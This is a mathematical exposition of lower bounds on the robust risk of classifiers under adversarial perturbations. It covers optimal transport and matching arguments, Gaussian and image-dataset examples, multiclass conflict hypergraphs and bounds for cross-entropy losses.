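Any other input that the adversary can reach from both points would work as well as the midpoint. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore state their theorem for any rule that assigns each input a set of allowed perturbations, under mild continuity conditions. This includes attacks that cannot be described by a distance, such as erasing pixels.

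### Why some classifier reaches the bound

The other half of the proof uses duality, which replaces the search for the best pairing with a search for the worst obstacle to pairing. Let $A$ be any closed set. Class 1 mass in $A$ can be paired within $2\varepsilon$ only with class 2 mass in the expansion $A^{+2\varepsilon}$. If $A$ holds more of class 1 than $A^{+2\varepsilon}$ holds of class 2, the excess must be paired at a greater distance, so $D$ is at least $q_1(A)-q_2(A^{+2\varepsilon})$. Strassen's theorem states that there are no other obstacles:

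$$D=\sup_{A\text{ closed}}\bigl(q_1(A)-q_2(A^{+2\varepsilon})\bigr).$$

Each set $A$ also defines a classifier that outputs 1 on $A^{+\varepsilon}$ and 2 elsewhere. The set $A$ and the complement of $A^{+2\varepsilon}$ are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so they can serve as the two separated sets in the earlier formula for $R^*_{\text{hard}}$. The robust risk of this classifier is therefore at most $\frac12\bigl(1-q_1(A)+q_2(A^{+2\varepsilon})\bigr)$. Choosing $A$ to maximize the difference in Strassen's theorem reduces this upper bound to $\frac12(1-D)$, which matches the lower bound.

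### Matching points in a finite dataset

For a finite dataset, $D$ and $R^*$ can be computed from the graph described earlier, whose edges join differently labelled points within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. Suppose each class has $N$ points of equal weight. If the largest matching (a set of edges that share no endpoint) has $m$ edges, then $D=1-m/N$ and $R^*=m/(2N)$.

At least $m$ errors are unavoidable, one for each matched pair. To find a classifier with only $m$ errors, we choose which point of each pair to give up:

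1. Start from the class 1 points that the matching leaves out. Follow every edge to class 2, then follow the matching edge back to class 1, and repeat until no new points turn up.
2. Every class 2 point reached in this way has a partner. Otherwise, swapping the matched and unmatched edges along the path to it would give a larger matching.
3. Give up the class 2 points that were reached and the class 1 points that were not. This takes exactly one point from each matched pair and no others.
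4. No edge joins the remaining points, since an edge from a reached class 1 point would have led to its class 2 endpoint. Remaining points of different classes are therefore more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and the nearest-set classifier is safe on all of them.

For example, let $\varepsilon=1$, with class 1 points at 0 and 3 and class 2 points at 1.5 and 6. The point at 1.5 conflicts with both class 1 points, but it can be matched only once, so $m=1$ and $R^*=1/4$. The procedure accepts an error at 1.5 and classifies the other three points robustly with a threshold at 4.5.

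Bhagoji and colleagues prove their general theorem by following similar chains through an optimal pairing of two continuous distributions.

If the points have unequal probabilities, the matching becomes a flow. Each class 1 point receives flow up to its probability, each class 2 point passes on flow up to its probability, and edges between conflicting points have unlimited capacity. $M$ is the maximum flow. A cut blocks the flow by removing points, and the minimum cut removes exactly the points that the best classifier fails to classify robustly. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the total probability of these points equals $M$.

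### Why randomizing does not help

The lower bound applies to randomized classifiers, and a hard classifier reaches it or comes arbitrarily close, so randomizing cannot lower the least robust risk. We can also directly turn any randomized two-class classifier into a hard one that is at least as good.

Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier answers 1 at $x$. For a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $h_t$ be the hard classifier that answers 1 where $g(x)>t$ and 2 elsewhere. At a class 1 point, let $a$ be the lowest value of $g$ that the adversary can reach. The adversary defeats $h_t$ at this point when $t$ is above $a$. This holds for a fraction $1-a$ of thresholds, which is also the randomized classifier's error at the point. The same reasoning applies at a class 2 point, using the highest reachable value of $g$. Averaged over all thresholds, the robust risk of $h_t$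 therefore equals that of the randomized classifier, so some threshold does at least as well. The argument fails with three classes because a single number no longer describes the prediction.

*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) describes a function that always gives an optimal classifier when thresholded at ½. The function is roughly the probability of one label given the perturbed input when the adversary attacks optimally. Predicting that label only where the function is above ½ gives the smallest optimal region for the label, and including the points where it equals ½ gives the largest.

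In 2022, Pydi and Jog proved that $R^*$ is the lowest ordinary error any classifier can achieve on some pair of perturbed class distributions, produced by an optimal attack that moves no mass by more than $\varepsilon$. In Euclidean space, this pair and an optimal hard classifier form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other allowed attack raises the classifier's error and no other classifier has a lower error under this attack.

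### Two Gaussian classes

Let the two classes be equally common and normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 and means −2 and 2, and let $\varepsilon=1$. Matching each point $x$ of class 1 with the point $x+4$ of class 2 puts every pair 4 apart. This is farther than $2\varepsilon=2$, so this pairing gives a lower bound of zero.

A better plan shifts class 1 right by 1 and class 2 left by 1. The shifted distributions have means −1 and 1, and their density curves overlap in an area of $2\Phi(-1)=0.317$. The overlapping mass came from points exactly 2 apart, so it can be paired at no cost. This gives $D\le0.683$ and $R^*\ge0.159$.

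A threshold at 0 has the same robust risk, since the adversary can defeat it on the class 1 points above −1 and the class 2 points below 1, and each of these sets has probability $\Phi(-1)=0.159$. So $R^*=0.159$, compared with $\Phi(-2)=0.023$ without an adversary. More generally, $R^*=\Phi(\varepsilon-2)$ for budgets up to 2:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
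| $R^*$ | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.5 |

When the budget $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2, a constant classifier is optimal and the threshold at 0 is worse than guessing. At $\varepsilon=3$, the threshold's robust risk is 0.84.

The best threshold stays at 0 up to that point, but this depends on the equal variances. Pydi and Jog also solve the case of two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances, where the optimal classifier assigns the narrower class to an interval around the mean. If the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the interval extends 1.57 on each side without an adversary and 2.24 at $\varepsilon=0.5$. The wider interval has a robust risk of 0.36 at that budget, compared with 0.40 for the original interval.

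Bhagoji and colleagues extend the equal-variance result to any number of dimensions and any symmetric convex set of perturbations, and show that a linear classifier is optimal. If the means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, every coordinate has independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the adversary has an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, then

$$R^*=\Phi(-\alpha),\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)^2}.$$

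The adversary can erase every coordinate whose mean is no larger than $\varepsilon$. Suppose one coordinate has mean 2 and a hundred others have mean 0.2. Without an adversary, the weak coordinates together are as informative as the strong one, and the lowest possible error is 0.002. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the adversary makes the weak coordinates useless, and the optimal classifier, which uses only the strong coordinate, has a robust risk of 0.036. The classifier that was optimal without an adversary has a robust risk of 0.10. Here too, robustness raises the ordinary error, from 0.002 to 0.023, because the robust classifier ignores the weak coordinates.

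### Bounds from simpler quantities

Outside such special cases, $D$ is hard to calculate, but any coupling gives a lower bound on $R^*$. The Wasserstein distance $W_p$ is a standard measure of how far mass must move to turn one distribution into another: the $p$-th root of the lowest average of $d(X_1,X_2)^p$. By Markov's inequality,

$$R^*\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(1-\Bigl(\frac{W_p}{2\varepsilon}\Bigr)^p\right).$$

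This bound is often too loose to be useful, as Pydi and Jog note. In the Gaussian example, $W_p=4$ for every $p$, so the bound is zero or negative until the budget reaches 2, where $R^*$ is already ½.

The limiting distance $W_\infty$ gives an exact test instead. Pydi and Jog prove that $D=0$ exactly when $W_\infty\le2\varepsilon$, meaning that some coupling pairs all the mass within $2\varepsilon$. For continuous distributions on the line, $W_\infty$ is the largest difference between corresponding quantiles. In the example with $[0,1]$ and $[2,4]$, the $t$-quantiles are $t$ and $2+2t$. These differ by at most 3, so robust classification becomes no better than guessing once the budget reaches 1.5.

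Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derives further bounds from how tightly each class surrounds a centre. Let $\alpha(t)$ be an upper bound on the fraction of each class farther than $t$ from its own centre, and let $r$ be the distance between the centres. Two points are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other if each is within $\varepsilon-r/2$ of its centre, so for budgets of at least $r/2$ his argument gives

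$$R^*\ \ge\ \tfrac12-\alpha\bigl(\varepsilon-r/2\bigr).$$

This bound requires little information, but it can be far from tight in high dimensions. For two Gaussian classes in 784 dimensions with identity covariance and means 20 apart, $R^*$ reaches ½ at a budget of 10. A typical point is 28 from its class mean, so the bound is uninformative until the budget reaches about 38.

The published bound is weaker still, because Dohmatob pairs two points only if the adversary can replace one directly with the other. For an adversary limited by distance, this means the points must be within $\varepsilon$ of each other instead of $2\varepsilon$. Two single-point classes $1.5\varepsilon$ apart have $R^*=1/2$, but his bound is zero. He also defines each class measure to have mass ½, while his formula $\frac12(1-D)$ requires mass 1. With mass ½, the formula would give a robust risk of at least 1/4 even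 for perfectly separated classes.

Dohmatob's formulas do not establish his conclusion that practitioners should use ordinary training on adversarially perturbed data instead of adversarial training, which generates new attacks as the classifier changes. If an optimal attack moves all the data to one point, every classifier does equally well on the perturbed data, even one that misclassifies every original input.

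### Measurements from 2019

Both 2019 papers calculated $R^*$ for pairs of classes from image datasets. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of the classes numbered 3 and 7 in MNIST, in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and in CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and horses. For each dataset, they calculated the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other, marked the pairs farther apart than $2\varepsilon$, and found the best matching.

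For comparison, they trained neural networks on adversarial examples and attacked them on the same images. The networks had a higher robust risk than the calculated minimum, and the gap grew with the budget, most clearly on CIFAR-10. The real gap may have been larger, since a stronger attack could have found more errors.

| Dataset | $\ell_2$ budget above which training failed to converge | $\ell_\infty$ budget at which $R^*$ is clearly above zero | Largest $\ell_\infty$ budget with effective robust training |
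|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | above 0.2 | 0.1 (earlier defences) |

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so $R^*$ must be ½ at that budget. For most smaller budgets, the $\ell_\infty$ bound was zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

Pydi and Jog compared classes 3 and 5, using 5,000 images of each, and added SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. For CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and dogs, $R^*$ was still zero at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 40/255, or 0.16.

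These values are exact for the sampled images, but on average they underestimate $R^*$ for the distribution they came from. The best classifier for the whole distribution has an average robust risk of $R^*$ on a random sample, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well. The difference can be extreme in high dimensions. If both classes were uniform on the same 784-dimensional cube, $R^*$ would be ½ at every budget, but 2,000 samples from each would almost certainly give zero for Euclidean budgets up to about 5. Dohmatob cites a result that the number of samples needed to estimate $D$ grows exponentially with the dimension. So even if a trained network's robust risk is above the calculated minimum, better training might not lower it on new images.

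To get bounds above zero, Pydi and Jog replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it and applied the Gaussian formula to each matched pair. With a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes, the lower bound for CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 3 rose from zero to 0.25. This bound applies only to the classification of noisy images, although they describe it as a limit on any algorithm trained with such noise. For a classifier trained on noisy images and tested on the originals, the lower bound is still zero. In 3,072 dimensions, the typical length of the noise is also about 28 times the average distance between the images. Even without an adversary, the formula gives an error of 0.16 for a pair at the average distance.

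### Separation and volume

$D$ depends on how much mass lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the other class, not on volume. For two Gaussian classes with identity covariance, $R^*$ depends only on the budget and the distance between the means. Adding dimensions of pure noise therefore leaves $R^*$ the same, even though it changes the volume of a set that holds 99% of a class by many orders of magnitude.

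In high-dimensional Euclidean space, however, a low $R^*$ does constrain volume. If $A$ is the best set in Strassen's theorem, then $A$ contains at least a fraction $D=1-2R^*$ of class 1, and the complement of $A^{+2\varepsilon}$ contains at least the same fraction of class 2. These two sets are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. For $R^*=0.01$, each set contains at least 98% of its class. If the data lie in a ball, the earlier bound on midpoints limits the volume of the smaller set, but the larger set can fill nearly all of the ball.

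## The least robust risk for three or more classes

With two classes, every unavoidable error comes from a pair of points that the adversary can move to the same input. With three classes, the adversary may be able to move three points to the same input, or only any two of them at a time. The least robust risk differs between these two cases, so knowing which pairs can reach the same input is no longer enough to calculate it. Dai and colleagues therefore record every group of points that can reach a common input, and calculate $R^*$ from these groups with a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum under linear constraints.

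### The conflict hypergraph

Suppose each point $v$ in a finite dataset has probability $p_v$. For a randomized classifier, the robust accuracy $a_v$ is the lowest probability it assigns to the true label of $v$ at any input the adversary can reach from $v$. The robust risk is then $1-\sum_v p_va_v$.

Suppose the adversary can move three points $u$, $v$ and $w$ of different classes to the same input $z$. Each point's robust accuracy is at most the probability the classifier gives its label at $z$, and these three probabilities add up to at most 1, so $a_u+a_v+a_w\le1$. The same reasoning applies to groups of any size.

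The conflict hypergraph has the data points as its vertices. Its hyperedges are all the sets of points, each from a different class, that share a reachable input. A single point counts as a hyperedge, which gives the constraint $a_v\le1$. No hyperedge has more than $K$ points, and every nonempty part of a hyperedge is also a hyperedge. Points of the same class never conflict, because one label is right for both. The linear program is

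$$1-R^*=\max_{a\ge0}\ \sum_v p_va_v\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{v\in e}a_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

Every classifier satisfies these constraints, and any values that satisfy them can be achieved by some classifier. To build this classifier, let $f_k(z)$ be the largest $a_v$ among the class $k$ points that can reach $z$, or 0 if there are none. The points that supply these maxima belong to different classes and all reach $z$, so they form a hyperedge and the $f_k(z)$ add up to at most 1. Any leftover probability can go to any label. The adversary can then move a data point $v$ only to inputs where its true label has probability at least $a_v$.

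The program therefore gives the exact value of $R^*$ and an optimal classifier. With two classes, the hyperedges are single points and pairs, and the program has the same value as the flow problem described earlier.

### The dual program as an attack

Every linear program with a finite optimum has a dual program with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives a weight $z_e\ge0$ to each hyperedge and solves

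$$\min_{z\ge0}\ \sum_e z_e\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{e\ni v}z_e\ge p_v\ \text{ for every point } v.$$

The weights describe an attack. For each hyperedge $e$, the adversary chooses one input that every point in $e$ can reach. When the data point $v$ is drawn, the adversary moves it to the input for $e$ with probability $z_e/p_v$, so each point in $e$ sends mass $z_e$ to that input. Any label a classifier gives the input is correct for at most one of these points, so the classifier is right on a mass of at most $z_e$. Its total accuracy is at most $\sum_ez_e$, and the best weights make this bound equal to $1-R^*$.

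If the weights at $v$ add up to more than $p_v$, the adversary uses probabilities that are each at most $z_e/p_v$ and add up to 1. (The paper says that each should be at least $z_e/p_v$, which is incorrect.) When the total exceeds $p_v$ in an optimal solution, every optimal classifier has zero robust accuracy at $v$.

### Three points at the corners of a triangle

Three equally likely points of different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side $s$, and an adversary can move each point by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary can move two of the points to the same input when $s\le2\varepsilon$. It can move all three to the same input only if it can move each to the centre, which is $s/\sqrt3$ from each corner, so this requires $s\le\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$, or about $1.73\varepsilon$.

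| Side of the triangle | Conflicts | $R^*$ | Lowest robust risk of a hard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s>2\varepsilon$ | none | 0 | 0 |
| $\sqrt3\,\varepsilon<s\le2\varepsilon$ | every pair, but not all three together | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $s\le\sqrt3\,\varepsilon$ | all three together | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the middle row, each pair of robust accuracies adds up to at most 1. Adding the three constraints gives $2(a_1+a_2+a_3)\le3$, so the average accuracy is at most 1/2. A randomized classifier reaches this by guessing evenly between two labels wherever two of the perturbation balls overlap. A hard classifier has a robust accuracy of 0 or 1 at each point, and at most one of the three can be 1, so it does no better than always predicting the same label. The optimal attack moves each corner to the midpoint of one of its two sides, chosen at random with equal probability.

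In the bottom row, the adversary moves every point to the centre, so a classifier can do no better than guess among the three labels, and randomizing no longer helps.

For unequal probabilities, let $p_{\max}$ be the largest of the three. Dai and colleagues show that the highest robust accuracy is $\max(p_{\max},1/2)$ if only pairs conflict and $p_{\max}$ if all three points share a reachable input. The shared input therefore raises $R^*$ only when every probability is below 1/2. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $R^*$ is 0.4 in both cases, and always giving the first label is optimal. With 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, $R^*$ is 0.5 if only pairs conflict and 0.6 if all three points share an input.

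The paper's text uses the symbol $L^*$ for these accuracies, although elsewhere it uses $L^*$ for the loss. For three equally likely points, a common input gives the adversary more options and raises the loss from 1/2 to 2/3. A reader who takes the accuracies as losses would conclude that a common input lowers the loss from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Why two classes never behave this way

With two classes, randomizing never lowers the least robust risk, as the earlier threshold argument showed. The linear program gives the same result because every conflict joins a class 1 point to a class 2 point. We can therefore raise the fractional accuracies $a_v$ in one class and lower those in the other by the same small amount without breaking a constraint. If we repeat this, each time choosing a direction that doesn't lower the total accuracy, every $a_v$ eventually becomes 0 or 1.

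This fails for the triangle. If we divide three mutually conflicting points into a group to raise and a group to lower, at least two of them end up in the same group, and raising both would break their constraint.

With more classes, the difference between hard and randomized classifiers can be larger. Take ten equally likely images of different classes, each black except for one white pixel in a different place. Any two images are $\sqrt2$ apart. The average of any $m$ of them is $\sqrt{1-1/m}$ from each, and no input is closer to all $m$. If $m$ is the size of the largest group that shares a reachable input, averaging the constraints over all groups of that size shows that the average accuracy is at most $1/m$. Setting every $a_v$ to $1/m$ achieves this bound, so $R^*=1-1/m$.

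| $\ell_2$ budget | Largest group with a common reachable input | $R^*$ | Lowest robust risk of a hard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.88 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a budget of 0.75, a hard classifier can be robust on only one of the ten images. A randomized classifier can be right half the time on all ten, because no input can be reached from more than two of the images within that budget.

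### What changes in the ℓ∞ distance

Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the set of allowed perturbations is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If every two intervals in a finite collection on a line intersect, the largest left endpoint is no greater than the smallest right endpoint, so all the intervals share a point. A box is a product of intervals, so the same argument applied to each coordinate shows that boxes also share a point if every two of them intersect. Restricting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 only shortens the intervals, so it doesn't affect the argument.

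Three points of different classes always share a reachable input if their pairwise $\ell_\infty$ distances are all at most $2\varepsilon$. For three equally likely points at equal distances, $R^*$ jumps from 0 to 2/3 once $\varepsilon$ reaches half that distance. For the ten images with one white pixel, it jumps from 0 to 0.9 at a budget of 0.5. Pairwise distances are enough to construct the conflict hypergraph, since its hyperedges are the groups of differently labelled points in which every pair is within $2\varepsilon$.

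Randomizing can still help in $\ell_\infty$. Let the budget be 1 and place five equally likely points at $(1,0)$, $(3,1)$, $(4,3)$, $(2,4)$ and $(0,2)$, with classes 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Each point is 2 away from the next, the last is 2 away from the first, and all other pairs are at least 3 apart. The conflicts therefore form a ring in which no three points conflict together. A hard classifier can be robust on at most two of the points, so its robust risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can have robust accuracy 1/2 at every point, which gives $R^*=1/2$. Rings with an odd number of points cannot occur with two classes, because the classes must alternate around the ring.

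### General distributions

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, extend the dual program to continuous distributions. Write $\mu_k=p_kq_k$ for the distribution of class $k$ scaled to have total mass $p_k$. The adversary moves each $\mu_k$ to some $\tilde\mu_k$, without moving any mass by more than $\varepsilon$. At each input, the best response is to predict the class that now has the most mass there. The classifier's accuracy is therefore the total mass of the smallest measure $\lambda$ that is at least as large as every $\tilde\mu_k$ everywhere, and the adversary tries to make it as small as possible:

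$$1-R^*=\min\bigl\{\lambda(\mathcal X)\;:\;\tilde\mu_k\le\lambda\ \text{and}\ W_\infty(\mu_k,\tilde\mu_k)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } k\bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathcal X$ is the input space and $\lambda(\mathcal X)$ is the total mass of $\lambda$. García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalized barycenter problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycenter is an average of several distributions that minimizes the total cost of transporting them onto it. In the generalized problem, $\lambda$ doesn't have to be a probability distribution, and each class only has to fit underneath it.

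In the triangle example with only pairwise conflicts, the optimal $\lambda$ has mass 1/6 at the midpoint of each side, for a total of 1/2. If all three points can reach the centre, the optimal $\lambda$ instead has mass 1/3 there.

The equivalent transport problem generalizes the pairing of two classes. For each nonempty set $A$ of classes, let $\pi_A$ describe how much mass the adversary gathers into groups with exactly one point from each class in $A$. Each group must have a common reachable input, and groups of one are allowed. Together, the groups must use up all the mass of every class. A classifier can be right about only one member of each group, so

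$$R^*=\max\ \sum_A(|A|-1)\,\pi_A(\text{all groups})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{A\ni k}(\text{class } k \text{ part of }\pi_A)=\mu_k\ \text{ for every } k.$$

With two classes, only groups of two contribute, and $R^*$ is the most mass that can be paired, as before. Transport among more than two distributions at once is called multimarginal transport.

García Trillos and colleagues write everything as a single transport plan, using $K$ identical copies of the whole labelled distribution. They add to each copy an artificial "ghost" point, which has as much mass as the data and fills the empty places in groups with fewer than $K$ members. The ghost point is unnecessary for two classes. Their theorem also covers adversaries who face a penalty that increases with distance instead of a fixed limit.

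Gathering points from as many classes as possible isn't always the best attack. Suppose three points of classes 1, 2 and 3 lie at the corners of a triangle with side $1.5\varepsilon$. Three more points each lie $1.9\varepsilon$ outward from one corner and have a different class from that corner. All six are equally likely. If the adversary gathers the three corners at the centre, a classifier can get one of them right along with all three outer points, so the robust risk is 1/3. If the adversary instead pairs each corner with its outer neighbour, the classifier can get only one point in each pair right, and the robust risk is 1/2.

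On a finite dataset, an optimal attack needs only finitely many destinations, at most one for each possible group of points whose labels are all different. Ten classes of 5,000 images each give about $10^{37}$ such groups, so calculations on real datasets usually limit the group size.

### Three Gaussian classes

The optimal attack on two Gaussian classes with equal covariance shifts both classes towards the midpoint of their means. With three classes, the corresponding shift gives only a lower bound on the least robust risk.

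Suppose three equally likely Gaussian classes in the plane have standard deviation 1 in every direction. Their means are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each at distance 3 from its centre. At $\varepsilon=1$, the adversary can shift every class by 1 towards the centre, so their means are then at distance 2. The lowest possible error on the shifted classes is 0.074, so $R^*\ge0.074$.

The classifier that predicts the class with the nearest mean gives an upper bound on $R^*$. It divides the plane into three equal sectors, and a point is safe only if it lies inside its own class's sector and more than 1 from the edges. This classifier's robust risk is 0.096, so $R^*$ lies between 0.074 and 0.096. Without an adversary, the lowest error is 0.009. For any two of these classes on their own, with equal shares, the least robust risk is 0.055.

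The shift towards the centre cannot be an optimal attack. The nearest-mean classifier is the only best response to it, apart from changes on a set of zero area, but a different attack raises that classifier's risk from 0.074 to 0.096. Far from the centre, moving points straight across the nearest boundary raises the risk more than moving them towards the centre.

If the budget $\varepsilon$ is large enough that every mean is within $\varepsilon$ of the centre, the adversary can shift all three classes onto the same distribution, so $R^*$ is exactly $2/3$. This holds for any three equally common classes that differ only in position.

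### When an optimal classifier exists

For a finite dataset, some classifier always attains $R^*$, because the linear program has a solution and the construction above turns that solution into a classifier. Continuous distributions need a more careful argument.

García Trillos and colleagues prove that an optimal attack exists whenever closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are in Euclidean space. They also prove that the classifier's side of the problem has the same optimal value. That side looks for functions $g_k$, one for each class, that maximize

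$$\sum_{k=1}^K\int g_k\,d\mu_k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{k\in A}g_k(x_k)\le1$$

whenever the points $x_k$ with $k\in A$ share a reachable input. The value $g_k(x)$ plays the part of the robust accuracy at $x$. The proof doesn't show that any particular functions attain the maximum. If some do, an optimal classifier is

$$f_k(z)=\max\Bigl\{0,\ \sup_{d(x,z)\le\varepsilon}g_k(x)\Bigr\},$$

where $x$ ranges over the support of class $k$, and any probability left over can go to any label. (The formula in an earlier version of the paper could give negative probabilities, and the authors have corrected it.)

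This $f_k$ must also be measurable for its risk to be defined. García Trillos and colleagues can guarantee this for finite data, or if the adversary's cost varies continuously with distance. A fixed budget doesn't meet the second condition, since the cost jumps from zero to infinity at distance $\varepsilon$. For fixed budgets, the existence theorem from their 2023 paper shows that an optimal randomized classifier exists in Euclidean space. This classifier and an optimal attack form a Nash equilibrium, as in the two-class case, except that the classifier may now have to randomize.

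Optimal classifiers are usually not unique, because predictions at inputs that the adversary cannot reach from any data point do not affect the robust risk.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

Neural networks are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy rather than robust risk itself. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability the network gives to the true label. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) calculates how low such losses can be under attack.

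For a finite dataset and a fixed budget, only the objective of the linear program changes. To increase the cross-entropy at a data point $v$, the adversary lowers the probability of the true label as far as possible, which again gives $a_v$. The achievable values of $a_v$ are therefore the same as before, and the least robust cross-entropy is

$$\min_{a\ge0}\ -\sum_vp_v\log a_v\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{v\in e}a_v\le1\ \text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

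Dai and colleagues make the same observation for any loss that depends only on the probability of the true label and decreases as that probability rises.

For three equally likely points at the corners of a triangle, the minimum is $\log2=0.69$ if only pairs conflict and $\log3=1.10$ if all three share a reachable input. Unequal probabilities show a difference between the two losses. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are:

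| Conflicts | $R^*$ | Least robust cross-entropy | Robust accuracies that minimize cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair, but not all three together | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 |
| All three together | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The common input doesn't affect $R^*$ here, because the optimal classifier gives up accuracy on the two rarer classes with or without it. Cross-entropy is infinite if the true label has probability zero, so a classifier that minimizes it has to keep some accuracy on every class. The minimum cross-entropy therefore rises considerably when the common input rules out an accuracy of 0.4 on both rare classes. If we draw labels at random from the classifier in the bottom row, its robust risk is 0.54. Always choosing its most probable label lowers this to the minimum of 0.40.

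For general distributions, García Trillos and García Trillos show that cross-entropy replaces the strict condition $\tilde\mu_k\le\lambda$ in the barycenter problem with a penalty. With a fixed budget, the least robust cross-entropy equals

$$1-\inf\Bigl\{\lambda(\mathcal X)+\sum_{k=1}^K\int\log\frac{d\tilde\mu_k}{d\lambda}\,d\tilde\mu_k\Bigr\}.$$

For any given attack, the best $\lambda$ is now the sum of the $\tilde\mu_k$, where before it was their maximum. Substituting this sum turns the expression into the conditional entropy of the label given the perturbed input. The lowest robust cross-entropy is therefore the maximum of this entropy over all attacks. In the example where all three points reach a common input, it is the entropy of the class shares, which is 0.90.

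The paper also covers a family of losses between the two. For $\alpha\ge0$ and $\alpha\ne1$, the $\alpha$-logarithmic loss is

$$-\frac{f_y(x)^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ this loss is the probability of an error, and it approaches cross-entropy as $\alpha$ tends to 1. The constraints on the robust accuracies are the same as before. The loss never decreases as $\alpha$ rises, so a lower bound for one value of $\alpha$ also holds for every larger value, though it may be loose. For $\alpha<1$, an optimal classifier can give some labels a probability of exactly zero, whereas for $\alpha\ge1$ the loss is infinite at probability zero.

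The main theorem requires only that the loss be convex in the predicted probabilities and that some prediction have a finite loss for every label, so it also applies to the quadratic loss. This is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the vector with a 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. It depends on the probabilities of the wrong labels too, so the robust accuracies alone no longer determine it. For this loss, García Trillos and García Trillos derive an explicit formula for the optimal classifier, which can also give some labels zero probability.

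### Numerical findings

García Trillos and García Trillos first tested the method on three classes in the plane. They drew 20 points per class from Gaussians with identity covariance and means $(-2,2)$, $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$. The minimum loss rose with both the budget and $\alpha$. It levelled off at 2/3 for $\alpha=0$ and at $\log3$ for cross-entropy, once the adversary could make all the labels indistinguishable.

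At $\varepsilon=1$, the optimal classifiers for these two losses differed by more than 0.1 only at points near the boundaries between the groups. There, the classifier for cross-entropy seemed to give more weight to each point's own label. Starting the solver for one value of $\alpha$ from the solution for a smaller value made it converge much faster.

The second test used 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with $\alpha$ equal to 0, 0.75 and 1. To keep the problem small, García Trillos and García Trillos included only conflicts among at most two or at most three classes. Including conflicts among three classes raised the lower bounds, but only slightly at small budgets. In $\ell_\infty$, the bounds rose in steps because the distances between images cluster around certain values. For cross-entropy with large $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the solver did not converge within its iteration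 limit. The bound for $\alpha=0.75$ is still valid for cross-entropy at these budgets, and is tighter than the bound for $\alpha=0$.

These figures are lower bounds even for the 200 images, because they leave out conflicts among all four digits. If the adversary can move every image to one common input, the least robust risk is 3/4 and the least robust cross-entropy is $\log4=1.39$. But the calculated bounds cannot exceed 2/3 and $\log3=1.10$, because a robust accuracy of 1/3 at every image satisfies all the constraints from groups of at most three.

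## Bounding many-class risk from pairs and small groups of classes

Calculating $R^*$ exactly for $K$ classes may require checking every group of up to $K$ points that the adversary can move to a common input. Working with pairs takes much less computation. Ten classes form only 45 pairs, and the two-class formula gives the minimum robust risk for each. These 45 values give lower and upper bounds on the ten-class risk, but the gap between such bounds widens as the number of classes grows.

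### What the two-class risks imply

Let $R^*_{ij}$ be the least robust risk when only classes $i$ and $j$ occur, equally often, and let $\bar R$ be the average of $R^*_{ij}$ over all pairs. Write $R^*_K$ for the least robust risk with all $K$ classes. If the classes are equally common, then

$$\bar R\ \le\ R^*_K\ \le\ (K-1)\,\bar R.$$

These inequalities are derived here rather than taken from a published theorem, but the lower bound is a special case of a result by Dai and colleagues described below.

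For the lower bound, let $e_k$ be the error of any given $K$-class classifier on class $k$ under attack. We get a classifier for classes $i$ and $j$ alone by keeping its probability for label $i$ and giving the rest to label $j$. This raises neither class's error, so $R^*_{ij}\le(e_i+e_j)/2$. Every class appears in the same number of pairs, so averaging the right-hand side over all pairs gives the average of the $e_k$, which is the original classifier's robust risk.

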